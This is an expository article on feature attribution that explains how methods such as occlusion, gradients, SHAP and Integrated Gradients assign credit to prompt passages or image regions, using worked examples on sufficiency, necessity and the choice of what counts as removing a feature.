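# The Feature Attribution Problem: Identifying Which Inputs Drive a Model's Prediction

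## What feature attribution asks

Feature attribution is the task of identifying which parts of an input, called features, account for a particular output of a machine-learning model. A feature may be a word of a prompt, a sentence of a document, a region of an image or a column of a table, and whoever asks the question decides how finely to divide the input. People ask mostly for practical reasons. Developers want to find the source of an error, and users want to know whether an answer that looks right has a sensible basis. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) gives the example of a doctor who receives a diagnosis computed from an X-ray and could check which pixels led to it.

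Suppose a language model summarises several documents and the summary contains a false statement. Anyone trying to fix the error would want to find the passage that led to it, if there is one. Such errors occur in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above many of its search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split the summaries they collected over 40 days in spring 2026 into 98,020 single claims and compared each claim with the pages cited for it. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. Another 7.0% had no counterpart in the text that the researchers could retrieve. These two groups probably have different causes. The model may have garbled a passage when it produced a contradicted claim, whereas a claim with no counterpart may come from the model's training or from part of a page that the crawler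 failed to capture.

A citation does not show whether a model garbled a passage in its documents or drew on its training. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the sources that support a statement from the sources that cause a model to generate it. Feature attribution is a search for the cause. If a model turns a correct sentence into a false claim, a search for support may find nothing, but a search for the cause should still find the original sentence. If the model drew on its training instead, the correct result is that no passage was responsible.

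The same problem arises with images. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and generates text, may caption a photograph and name an object that is not in it. This error is called an object hallucination, and early work on these models concentrated on errors of this kind, according to *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026). The aim of attribution here is to find the region of the image that led the model to name the object. Sometimes there is such a region, even though the object is absent. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, studied wrong answers to yes/no questions about objects. When the model LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard that was not there, their method traced the error to a surfboard. In other cases no region is responsible, because the extra object may come more from language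 patterns, in which some words tend to follow others whatever the image shows.

Attribution assumes that the false words in a response have already been found, which is a separate task. Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, report on a competition in which 27 teams had to mark errors, such as invented objects, in responses about images. The best systems' markings overlapped with human annotators' by only about half (0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1).

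### One output, one input

The false fact and the missing snowboard each concern a single output for a single input, whereas global feature importance concerns which features matter across many inputs. A bank might find that income is the most important column in its credit model overall, but that it had almost nothing to do with the refusal of one applicant, whose file showed a recent bankruptcy. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applies both a general method and a single-input method to an image classifier. The first generates an artificial picture that maximises the score for a class, which gives an idea of what the network responds to in general. The second ranks the pixels of one photograph by their influence on the score. Only the second is feature attribution, and its ranking supports no conclusions about other photographs.

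An output also has causes outside its input. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feature attribution from data attribution, which scores the training examples, and from component attribution, which scores internal parts of the model such as neurons or layers. To explain the false fact in the summary, one could look for the passage in the prompt, the training documents or the neurons responsible for it. Feature attribution leaves the trained model unchanged and varies or analyses the input, while the most direct form of data attribution removes a training example, retrains the model and compares the results. Zhang and colleagues argue that the three fields share their techniques (perturbing something and measuring the effect, computing gradients, fitting a linear approximation) and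 differ mainly in what they apply them to. Even so, one kind of attribution can't replace another. In one of the paper's examples, feature attribution gives no sign that a model relies on sensitive features, while component attribution finds neurons that encode a biased pattern.

### Scores, tokens and gradients

A trained model is a function that takes numbers and returns numbers, and every attribution method needs one number to explain, which can be one of the model's outputs. An image classifier, for instance, takes the red, green and blue values of every pixel and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category. In the running example of Unofficial Google Data Science, a classifier gives a photograph of a fireboat a score of 0.999961 for the category "fireboat", and the attribution problem is to identify which pixels account for that score.

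A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products, so each product is that feature's share of the score, leaving aside a constant term. The fireboat network has 22 layers with nonlinear steps between them, so no pixel has a single coefficient. One can still compute the gradient, which gives, for each input number, the rate at which the score changes when that number changes very slightly. Simonyan and colleagues interpret a large gradient as marking the pixels that one needs to change least in order to affect the score most. The gradient therefore describes the effect of small changes to the picture. It is less clear whether it also shows which pixels produced the score, and much of the later work on gradients starts from that doubt.

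Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. Each number in the list gets its own gradient, so the gradients must be combined into one value per token. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies gradient-based attribution to a model's internal activations, adds up the values at each token's position.

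Most language models generate their response one token at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far, then the software picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and attribution methods commonly use this product, or its logarithm, as the score. The goal is then to find which features of the input make the response as probable as it is. Vision-language models usually work the same way, except that the sequence also contains tokens for small patches of the image.

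*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion models as learning to reverse a controlled process of adding noise. A diffusion image generator starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt, until a picture remains. Some language models similarly start from masked text and fill in its positions over many steps, in no fixed left-to-right order.

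### From classifiers to generated text and images

Many of the standard methods date from 2013 to 2017, when the models to be explained were mostly classifiers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position, a technique now known as occlusion. Covering a dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and if the ball in the photograph stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball". A month later, Simonyan and colleagues published gradient-based saliency maps, which need only a single backward pass through the network. LIME (2016) fits a simple linear model to the behaviour of a complicated one around a single input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients followed in 2017. SHAP approximates a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players, while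 Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. Researchers in 2026 still run Integrated Gradients on language models.

A classifier outputs one label with one score, but a generative model produces a long series of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) shows that the same attribution method can then give different maps for different questions about the same token. The example is a request to translate "The dog is black" into French, which produces "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" deserve credit if one wants to know why "noir" came next, because they help to predict it, while "black" deserves credit if one wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from.

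Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on the model OLMoE for 120 questions from a public dataset, allowing all text before the next token to receive attribution. The model's own earlier output received 29% of the attribution, and the user's question 25%. Someone debugging the false fact in the summary might see a similar map, with most of the attribution on the words just before the error, and conclude that the source documents played no part in it. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The map may correctly show how the next token became likely, but it does not show which passage, if any, shaped the false claim. The distinction matters in practice because tracing the error to the model's earlier output leads to changes in how the model generates text, while tracing it to the sources leads to a particular span of a document.

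Long responses also make attribution harder because an input can affect the answer through the text generated before it. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, examined vision-language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In one example, the important evidence is an officer's cap, which influences the answer through words in the reasoning such as "wearing" and "badge". When they counted only direct contributions to the answer, the cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches. It ranked 51st when they followed the strongest single path through the reasoning, and 2nd when they added up all paths. Direct scoring can therefore give a relevant region a low rank. The example calls for some caution, because people looking at the picture decided that the cap was the important evidence, and a model can reach the same answer in another way.

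Diffusion models again widen the choice of question. Nguyen points out that when a diffusion language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", one may ask which words of the prompt mattered, but also which denoising stage did most to commit the output to Paris rather than another capital. If the output is a picture, there is no label to start from, so a user who asked for a dog on a red sofa and got a red dog must first decide whether to explain the whole image, the dog or its colour.

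### What an answer looks like

An attribution can be a set of scores, a ranking or a subset of the features. For example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues score every sentence of the supplied documents by its importance to the response. Scores carry the most information of the three because they show how much more one feature matters than another.

A ranking keeps only the order of the inputs. Yuan and colleagues aim to rank image patches and prompt words together in a single list, which is difficult. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, but neither of two earlier methods ranked any image patch in its top ten. Much of each list was answer-option letters, punctuation and words from the question. Yuan and colleagues' own method ranked seven patches in the top ten.

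Chen and colleagues instead treat attribution as choosing a subset of the image. They divide the image into regions and search for a small set that affects the output in two ways. Keeping only these regions should be enough to make the output probable, and removing them should make it less probable. The search adds one region at a time, so it also orders the regions.

Sorting scores gives a ranking, and keeping the top few features gives a subset, though not always the best subset of that size. Suppose two passages both give the date of a merger, a third names the companies, and a sentence in the summary states both the date and the names. The two passages with the date may well rank highest, although either of them together with the third would do more to reproduce the sentence. When features overlap like this, it matters whether one asked for scores, a ranking or a subset at the start.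 Without such overlap, a short subset is often enough. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, two of the 98 sentences in the context appeared to be primarily responsible for a response about the weather in Antarctica.

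## The general formulation and why it fits prompts and images alike

We can state feature attribution as a choice among subsets of the input. Let U be the set of all features, such as the passages in a prompt or the regions of a photograph, and let S be any subset of U. The masked input keeps the features in S and replaces the rest with a baseline, which is a stand-in that should carry no information, such as a grey patch or a mask token. The score function v(S) is the number the model assigns to the output in question when given the masked input. For a language model's answer, v(S) could be the probability of that answer when the prompt keeps only the passages in S.

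*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing methods in these terms, including SHAP, LIME and occlusion. It treats each method as a set of three choices: how to remove features, which number to track, and how to summarise the results. The results need summarising because n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Four passages have 16 subsets, while a photograph divided into 64 regions has about 18 quintillion.

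For pictures, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, write the masked input as m·x + (1 − m)·x₀. The mask m is 1 in kept regions, where pixels come from the original picture x, and 0 elsewhere, where they come from the baseline picture x₀. Covert and colleagues require that v(S) depend only on the features in S, but some common ways of removing features don't meet this requirement. Blurring part of a photograph, for example, may leave a mountain recognisable, so the model can still use it.

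When scores lie between 0 and 1, the sufficiency of S is v(S), which measures how probable the output stays when the model gets only S. The necessity of S is 1 − v(U∖S), where U∖S is all the features outside S. It is high when the output becomes improbable without S. For someone tracing a false claim in a summary, sufficiency measures whether the suspected passages would produce the claim on their own, and necessity measures whether deleting them would remove it.

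Many methods look for a subset that scores well on both. Chen and colleagues add the two scores. The sum equals 1 + v(S) − v(U∖S), so maximising it means splitting the input into two parts whose scores differ as much as possible. Gu and colleagues allow unequal weights, but their main experiments use only sufficiency, which takes one model run per subset instead of two.

### An example with four passages

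Suppose a user asks a language model what year a bridge opened and supplies four passages. A and B are news reports that each mention the year in passing. C gives the date construction began and D gives how long it took, so they reveal the year only when combined. Let the probability of the model's answer be 0.9 whenever C and D are both present. Without that pair, it is 0.6 if at least one of A and B is present, and 0 otherwise. A real model would not give such round numbers, and it would sometimes guess the year without any passages, but these values make the arithmetic easy to check.

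| Subset S | Sufficiency v(S) | Score of the remaining passages | Necessity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 (B, C, D) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 (A, B, D) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A, B | 0.6 | 0.9 (C, D) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| A, C | 0.6 | 0.6 (B, D) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| C, D | 0.9 | 0.6 (A, B) | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| A, C, D | 0.9 | 0.6 (B) | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 (D) | 1.0 | 1.6 |

B has the same values as A, and D has the same values as C. The best pair is C and D, both on sufficiency alone and on the sum. A and B have a necessity of only 0.1, and even this overstates their importance, because the full prompt scores 0.9 and so removing nothing also gives a necessity of 0.1. The same 0.1 is included in every row, so it does not affect comparisons between subsets, but it does not represent a drop in the answer's probability.

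Although C and D are the best pair, deleting them leaves the answer at 0.6 because A and B back it up. Preventing the answer requires deleting A, B and either C or D. This is why A, B and C have a higher sum than A, C and D, even though their sufficiency is lower. A, C and D are the better choice of three for reproducing the answer, while A, B and C are better for preventing it.

### A subset, a smallest subset or an ordering

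The simplest version of the problem is to find the subset of k features with the highest score, for a fixed size k. In the example, the solution is A or B when k = 1, and C and D together when k = 2.

Alternatively, one can set a threshold and ask for the smallest subset whose score reaches it. A threshold of 0.5 again gives A or B, while 0.8 gives C and D. An advantage of this version is that it can return an empty subset. If a false claim comes from the model's training, it stays about as probable without any passages, so the smallest sufficient subset is empty. A search for the best two passages would still return two. Chen and colleagues reason similarly that if a word has nothing to do with an image, its probability should stay stable however one alters the image. They also point out that a word's probability can rise and then fall as one restores regions of the image, so a larger subset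 does not always have a higher score.

The most demanding version of the problem is to order all the features so that, for every k, the first k are the best subset of that size. No ordering does this in the example, because the best single passage is A or B but the best pair is C and D. Scoring the passages has the same limitation, since sorting the scores produces an ordering. Whatever scores a method assigns to the four passages, either the top one or the top two will be a worse subset than necessary. Gu and colleagues make the same point about images, where the best set of k regions need not be the first k in a ranking built one region at a time. They argue that many uses need only a small set of regions, in which case it makes sense to search for that set directly.

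If one does need an ordering, some compromise is necessary. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, define the best ordering as the one with the highest total score over all its beginnings. Using v(S) as the score, the ordering A, C, D, B gets 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.0. Starting with C and D gives only 0 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7, because C alone scores 0. The best ordering therefore starts with A and C, which together score no higher than A alone. If one uses the sum of sufficiency and necessity instead, the best ordering is A, C, B, D, which still starts with A and C.

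If every feature contributed a fixed amount regardless of the others, the k features with the highest scores would also be the best subset of size k, and all three versions would agree. They can disagree because features interact, meaning that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang et al., 2026) gives the examples of a double negative, which reverses the sentiment of a sentence, and questions that require a model to combine several documents.

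They also describe a case in which single scores were misleading. They changed the trolley problem, a dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley, so that the right answer was obvious, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini still got it right only 8% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors mostly to individual occurrences of the word "trolley", yet replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect. The researchers' own method, which looks for groups of features that act together, identified two occurrences of "trolley" along with "pulling" and "lever". When they replaced all four words with synonyms, the model almost never failed. This is a single prompt and a fairly old model, so it is hard to know how common such cases are. Butler and colleagues assume that only a few interactions drive any one output and that each involves only a few features. If that is right, short subsets should often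 be enough, although finding them still takes a clever search.

### Why the same statement covers text and images

Nothing in the definitions above refers to words or pixels. They require a finite list of units, a way to run the model without some of them, and one number for the output. Very different systems can meet these requirements:

| System | Units that can receive credit | Running it without some units | One number for the output |
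|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for rows of a table | Columns | Substitute an average or values from other rows | Probability of the predicted class |
| Language model with a prompt | Passages, sentences or words | Leave them out or mask them | Probability of the original response |
| Vision-language model looking at an image | Regions of the image | Cover them in grey | Probability of the words in question |
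| Image generator with a prompt | Words or tokens | Replace their encodings with those of empty padding | Whether the picture contains a given object |
| Image editor with an instruction and a picture | Words of the instruction and regions of the picture | Leave out words, cover regions | Similarity to the original edited picture |

*Where Not to Learn* uses the same formulation, the sum of sufficiency and necessity, for an image classifier and for an agent that looks at a screen and decides where to click. For the classifier, v(S) is the probability of one class. The agent writes out its reasoning and action as text, so v(S) is the sum of the probabilities of the tokens in that text. The method requires access only to the inputs and output probabilities, so it can be used on both models despite their different architectures.

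*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2026) applies one procedure to language models and image editors. The procedure leaves out some words of the prompt, runs the model on each shortened version, measures how far the new output is from the original, and fits a linear model with a coefficient for each word. For the editor, every run uses the same input picture, so only the instruction varies. Given versions of the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", the editor InstructPix2Pix produced snowy scenes when "snowing" was kept and scenes without snow when it was removed. This set-up attributes nothing to the picture itself, but one could also give its regions coefficients and cover some of them in each run.

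### Where the framing strains

For text, the division into units is mostly obvious. Images are harder to divide because a single pixel or small patch rarely matters on its own. *Beyond Intermediate States* (2025) removed the token of one image patch at a time from a vision-language model's input, but the predicted probabilities barely changed, so it removed three-by-three blocks of patches instead. Testing the patches one by one would have made them all look irrelevant, even if the model depended heavily on the image.

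Chen and colleagues and Gu and colleagues therefore group pixels into superpixels, small areas of similar colour. The result depends on how one draws the boundaries. Small regions can split an object into pieces that mean little by themselves, while large ones mix the object with its background. Text has a milder form of this problem. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) starts with whole sentences and then divides only the most important ones into phrases or words, which also reduces the number of model runs.

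A unit can also contain information from its neighbours. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, studied image generators in which a text encoder first turns the prompt into one vector per token. They kept some tokens' vectors, replaced the rest with padding, and examined the resulting images. Of the three tokens that make up "pelican", only "lic" produced a pelican on its own, which was possible because the encoder had already processed the whole word. Information can also leak between separate words. From the prompt "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" alone produced a pool table, so "pool" would get credit that partly belongs to "table". In the terms of Covert and colleagues, replacing "table" after the encoder does not fully remove it, just as blurring does not fully remove a mountain. Such leakage seems to be the exception, as Kaplan and colleagues found it in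 about 11% of the pairs of words or expressions they tested.

### Reducing a response or a picture to one number

A classifier already outputs a score, but for generated output we have to construct one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns a text into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, they take the average log-probability of the tokens in the original response. Many commercial models return only text, so for these one can generate a new response to the masked prompt and measure how similar it is to the original. Some of these text-only scores led to explanations close to those based on probabilities, although this depended on the model and the task.

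For pictures, there is usually no convenient probability to use. Dehghani uses DINOv2, a model that converts an image into a list of numbers describing its content, and compares two pictures by the distance between their lists. A large distance means the output has changed a lot, so one has to reverse it to obtain v(S). The distance also combines all changes into one number. A picture without snow and a picture with snow but a different house could be equally far from the original, even though a user who cares only about the snow would want to tell them apart.

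Kaplan and colleagues avoid this by asking a vision-language model a yes/no question about each picture, such as whether it contains a pelican. The score then measures the right thing, but the vision-language model's mistakes affect it. In a check against human annotators on 100 cases, that model was right 93% of the time about whether a single token had produced the object and 81% of the time about whether one object had leaked into another's token. Errors of this size matter little for averages over thousands of prompts, but they matter more when explaining a single picture.

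Randomness complicates attribution further. Given the same prompt, a diffusion image generator produces a different picture for each random seed, the number that determines the starting noise. The differences are large enough that *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) proposes choosing the seed to get better pictures. If the seed changes whenever one removes a word, one cannot tell whether the word or the noise changed the picture. One therefore has to hold the seed fixed, and v(S) then describes the effect of the words for that seed only. Repeating the test with several seeds, as Kaplan and colleagues did with five per prompt, gives some idea of whether the result is more general. Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random too, but scoring the original response instead of generating a new one avoids the problem.

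### Ranking words and image regions together

When a model receives both text and an image, a single list of scores has to compare the two. Such a list often underrates the image, as in the example of the two dogs, where punctuation and answer letters crowded out every image patch. To address this, Yuan and colleagues first measure how much the image and the text each matter as a whole. They mask all of the image, then all of the text, then both, and record how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. The image's contribution is the average of the fall from masking the image first and the additional fall from masking it after the text.

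Suppose the falls are 6 for the image, 4 for the text and 8 for both. The image adds 8 − 4 = 4 after the text, so it gets the average of 6 and 4, which is 5. The text adds 8 − 6 = 2 after the image, so it gets the average of 4 and 2, which is 3. The method then rescales the scores of the image patches so that together they make up five-eighths of the total. This keeps the patches in the same order relative to each other and changes only where they rank among the words.

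The rescaling helped only slightly in the researchers' tests. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how quickly the response became probable again as they restored features from the top of the list, and the rescaling raised this score from 0.602 to 0.610. Following contributions through the model's written reasoning made far more difference, as the score was 0.470 without that step.

Asking for a subset avoids part of the difficulty, since one can measure v(S) for any mixture of words and image regions without first putting their scores on a common scale. But a limit of, say, five features counts a comma and a tenth of the photograph as one feature each, so the choice of units largely decides whether the subset consists of text or image regions.

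### Image content as input and as output

An image can be the input or the output. When a vision-language model describes a photograph, the regions of the photograph are features and can receive credit. When a generator makes a picture from a prompt, the words are the features, and the regions of the picture belong to the output. One can choose to explain a single region of that picture, just as one can choose to explain a single sentence of a summary. For the user who asked for a dog on a red sofa and got a red dog, v(S) could measure how red the dog is.

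The two cases are easy to mix up because both produce coloured maps on a picture. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) draw such maps on images generated by Stable Diffusion, one for each word of the prompt. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) explains that the method averages the model's attention to a word over all the steps of generation. If the map for "red" lights up on the dog, this suggests that the word influenced those pixels, which are part of the output and not inputs. To find out which words account for the dog's colour, one would have to compare the maps of all the words at that spot. Even then, the values would come from attention inside the model and not from removing words, so they might differ from v(S).

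Some systems have images as both input and output. In *I2AM*, Park and Jang (2024) examine virtual try-on models, which take a photograph of a garment and generate a picture of a person wearing it. They draw one map on the generated picture, showing where the garment photograph had the most influence, and another on the photograph, showing which parts contributed the most. In one example, the map on the photograph seemed to show that the model had not used the logo. A more detailed map showed what the model had taken from the photograph for a single patch of the generated picture. A logo covers only a small part of a shirt, so its influence can easily disappear in an average over the whole picture, even if it accounts for nearly everything in one corner.

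## Choosing the output, the eligible inputs and the meaning of removal

Before computing an attribution, a user has to choose which output to explain, which parts of the input can receive credit, how finely to divide those parts, and what to substitute for a removed part. Attribution software usually has defaults for these choices, so users can easily make them without noticing, yet each choice can change which features rank highest.

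### Stating the question

Nguyen proposes settling the question in advance with an "attribution contract" of five parts. The score is the number to explain, such as the probability of a token. The output is the part of the response that the score describes, which may be one token, a sentence or the whole text. The eligible features are the inputs that may receive credit. The fixed inputs keep their real values throughout, so they get no credit. The generation process is how the model produces the response, for example from left to right or by denoising.

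In the translation of "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the model, the prompt and the process stay the same, but there are at least three contracts:

| Setting | Score | Held fixed | Eligible for credit | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | Log-probability of "noir" | Nothing | The prompt and "Le chien est" | What made "noir" likely at this point? |
| Prompt-conditioned | Log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | The prompt | Which words of the prompt led to "noir", given the text so far? |
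| Span-level | Log-probability of the whole translation | The whole translation | The prompt | Which words of the prompt led to this translation? |

Holding "Le chien est" fixed moves most of the credit for "noir" to "black". The span-level score is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the generated tokens, so "dog" can also receive credit for helping to produce "chien".

Holding the earlier text fixed can understate the prompt's influence when a response reasons its way to an answer. Suppose that, in the bridge example, the model writes "Work began in 1928 and took four years, so the bridge opened in 1932." With everything before "1932" held fixed, passages C and D would get little credit for the year, because the response already contains the two facts that the model took from them. The span-level setting would still credit them for "1928" and "four years". *Explaining the Reasoning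 of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead treats each generated token as a separate classification, computes an attribution for it over all the tokens before it, and links these attributions so that credit can pass back through the response to the prompt.

### How much the choice changes the result

Nguyen's experiment with OLMoE indicates roughly how large the effect is. In the local setting, 29% of the attribution went to the model's own earlier tokens, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the question), and 36% to formatting tokens. Much of the formatting share went to the marker at the start of the sequence, which has no content but tends to attract the model's attention.

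Nguyen then held the generated text fixed and compared the two rankings of the prompt tokens. Their rank correlation was 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and only about half of the top five tokens were the same. Holding the generated text fixed removes its tokens from the ranking, but it also changes the order of the prompt tokens. This happens because Integrated Gradients introduces tokens gradually from a blank baseline, and the gradients of the prompt tokens depend on whether the generated text is introduced with them or is present from the start.

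Changing the score had a similar effect. Nguyen compared three scores for the same output token: its logit (the raw value the model computes before converting to probabilities), its probability, and the logarithm of that probability. The rank correlations were 0.62 between logit and probability, 0.57 between logit and log-probability, and 0.47 between probability and log-probability. Probability and log-probability can rank the input tokens differently, even though they always rise and fall together, because Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path on which the probability changes. At any single point, the two gradients differ only by a common factor, the probability itself, so they would give the same ranking. Along the path that factor varies, and using the probability gives more weight to the stretches where the output token is already likely.

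All these figures come from one method and one model, with answers of at most 16 tokens, so the exact correlations may not carry over to other models. The scores in these experiments also often failed to add up to the change in the output, which is a separate problem. Still, the figures show that two people can both report "the Integrated Gradients attribution" of a token and disagree about half of the most important words.

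### The self-attribution fallacy

The self-attribution fallacy means reading a result from the local setting as if it came from the prompt-conditioned one. For the false fact in a summary, the remedy is to repeat the attribution with the summary up to the error held fixed and only the source documents eligible. Without this step, the mistake probably becomes more tempting as responses get longer. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) traced generated tokens back to the prompt and to the text generated so far, and found that early tokens depended strongly on the prompt, while later ones depended increasingly on the model's own text.

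Restricting credit to the prompt carries the opposite risk. Many tools rescale the scores to add up to 100%, so the source documents share all of the credit even if they hardly affected the false fact. The scores before rescaling show whether the documents had much effect. Nguyen's contract does not determine which setting is right for a given purpose, but it makes this kind of mismatch easier to spot.

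### Why this word and not that one

The next word in a sentence has to fit the grammar, the topic and the meaning, and a single set of attribution scores mixes the evidence for all three. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of the language model GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary gradient-based attribution puts most of the weight on "from". This is true but not very informative, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing" and thousands of verbs would fit.

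Yin and Neubig therefore explain why the model chose one word over a particular alternative. The score is the model's output for "barking" minus its output for the alternative. The important input word is "dog" when the alternative is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking".

Evidence that favours both words equally cancels out. Suppose that removing "from" lowers the logits of "barking" and "crying" by 4 each, while removing "dog" lowers the logit of "barking" by 2 and leaves that of "crying" unchanged. An ordinary attribution for "barking" would give "from" a score of 4 and "dog" a score of 2, whereas the contrastive scores are 0 and 2. The contrastive method also removes the need to choose between logits and log-probabilities, because the difference between the two words is the same in both.

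Yin and Neubig tested this idea on sentences in which grammar determines which earlier word should matter. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive attributions usually agreed better with the grammatical rule than ordinary ones, which were sometimes no better than random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the predicted word. Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient-based scores and 65.6% with contrastive ones, so the practical gain was small.

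Finding a suitable alternative is harder outside such prepared sentences. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on standard benchmarks. For each mistake, they looked for the first token where the response went wrong and a replacement that would have put it back on a correct path. They found a clear pair for 41% of the failures in mathematics, but only 17% to 21% of those in coding, instruction following and longer tasks with tools.

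Where a pair could be found, the attribution was often useful. In one case, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas, but the smallest model used a comma anyway. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not made that model less likely to write a comma, although it did have this effect in a larger model. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. In the bridge example, the right year is an obvious alternative to a wrong one, but a sentence that should not be in the summary at all has no such alternative, so contrastive attribution fits it less well.

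### How finely to divide the input

Large units need fewer model runs and are easier to interpret, but they show less precisely where the important information is. They can also hide interactions. If passages C and D were two sentences in one document, and we treated documents as the units, that document alone would score 0.9. It would be the best single unit and also belong to the best pair, so the conflict between the best single passage and the best pair would disappear. But the result would no longer show that the model had combined two facts, and anyone checking the answer would have to read the whole document to find them.

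Small units are more precise, but their effects overlap with those of their neighbours. If passage A mentioned the year twice, deleting either mention alone would change nothing, so a method that removes one word at a time would give both a score of zero. Small units also increase the number of subsets, which exceeds a trillion for forty words.

Adding up the scores of small units does not always give the importance of the larger unit they form. With all four passages present, removing C lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.6, and so does removing D. The two drops add up to 0.6, but removing both passages lowers the probability by only 0.3, because C and D help only when both are present. It is therefore better to measure a document's importance by removing the whole document, at least when its sentences depend on each other.

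Text models process tokens, but a token may be only part of a word or a year. Sentences and passages suit a reader who wants to check a claim. For images, *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) argues that the choice of unit deserves as much attention as the choice of method. Square patches are convenient for many models, but their edges follow a grid rather than the contents of the picture. Superpixels follow the colours better, but a superpixel in one photograph has no counterpart in another, so one cannot average their scores over many pictures.

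Prabhakaran and colleagues instead use connected shapes that are brighter or darker than their surroundings, and label each by size and geometry. A small circle or a large elongated shape means the same thing in every picture, which makes comparisons possible. But small shapes lie inside larger ones, so removing a small shape has no effect while a larger shape that contains it is still present. Pixels outside all the shapes always stay in the picture, so they can't receive credit even if the classifier relies on them.

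### Ways of removing a feature

Most models cannot accept an input with a gap in it. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, and a credit model needs a value for every column. To compute v(S), one therefore has to turn a model of complete inputs into a function of subsets. Besides ignoring the absent features, this function should agree with the original model when all features are present, according to Covert and colleagues. Many functions satisfy both conditions, although blurring fails the first, because a blurred picture still depends on the removed pixels. Existing methods remove features in a variety of ways:

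| Way of removing | What the model receives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text | The remaining text may be ungrammatical, and pixels or columns can't simply be left out |
| Fixed placeholder, such as zeros, grey or a mask token | An input of the same size with a neutral value in the gap | The placeholder may itself affect the output |
| Blurring | A picture without fine detail | Large shapes remain visible |
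| Values from other examples | Many mixed inputs, whose outputs one averages | Some of the mixtures could never occur |
| Values that fit the features kept | Many plausible inputs, whose outputs one averages | One has to model how the features depend on each other |
| A separate model for each subset | Only the features kept | The results describe several models, and training them is expensive |

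A placeholder is simple but rarely neutral. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) points out that filling a gap with zeros or an average value adds something artificial to the input, such as black or grey spots in a picture. A placeholder can also be too similar to what it replaces. Covering a grey road with a grey placeholder changes the picture very little, so the road will seem unimportant even if the classifier depends on it.

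The strictness of a sufficiency test also depends on what replaces the removed inputs. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three standards for a sufficient subset of inputs. Depending on the standard, the classifier's prediction must stay the same when the other inputs are set to one chosen placeholder, with high probability when their values are drawn from some distribution, or for every value they could take within a certain range. Passages C and D are enough to produce the year when A and B are absent, but they might not be enough if A and B were replaced by two reports that gave a different year. They could therefore pass the first test and fail the third.

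### When features are correlated

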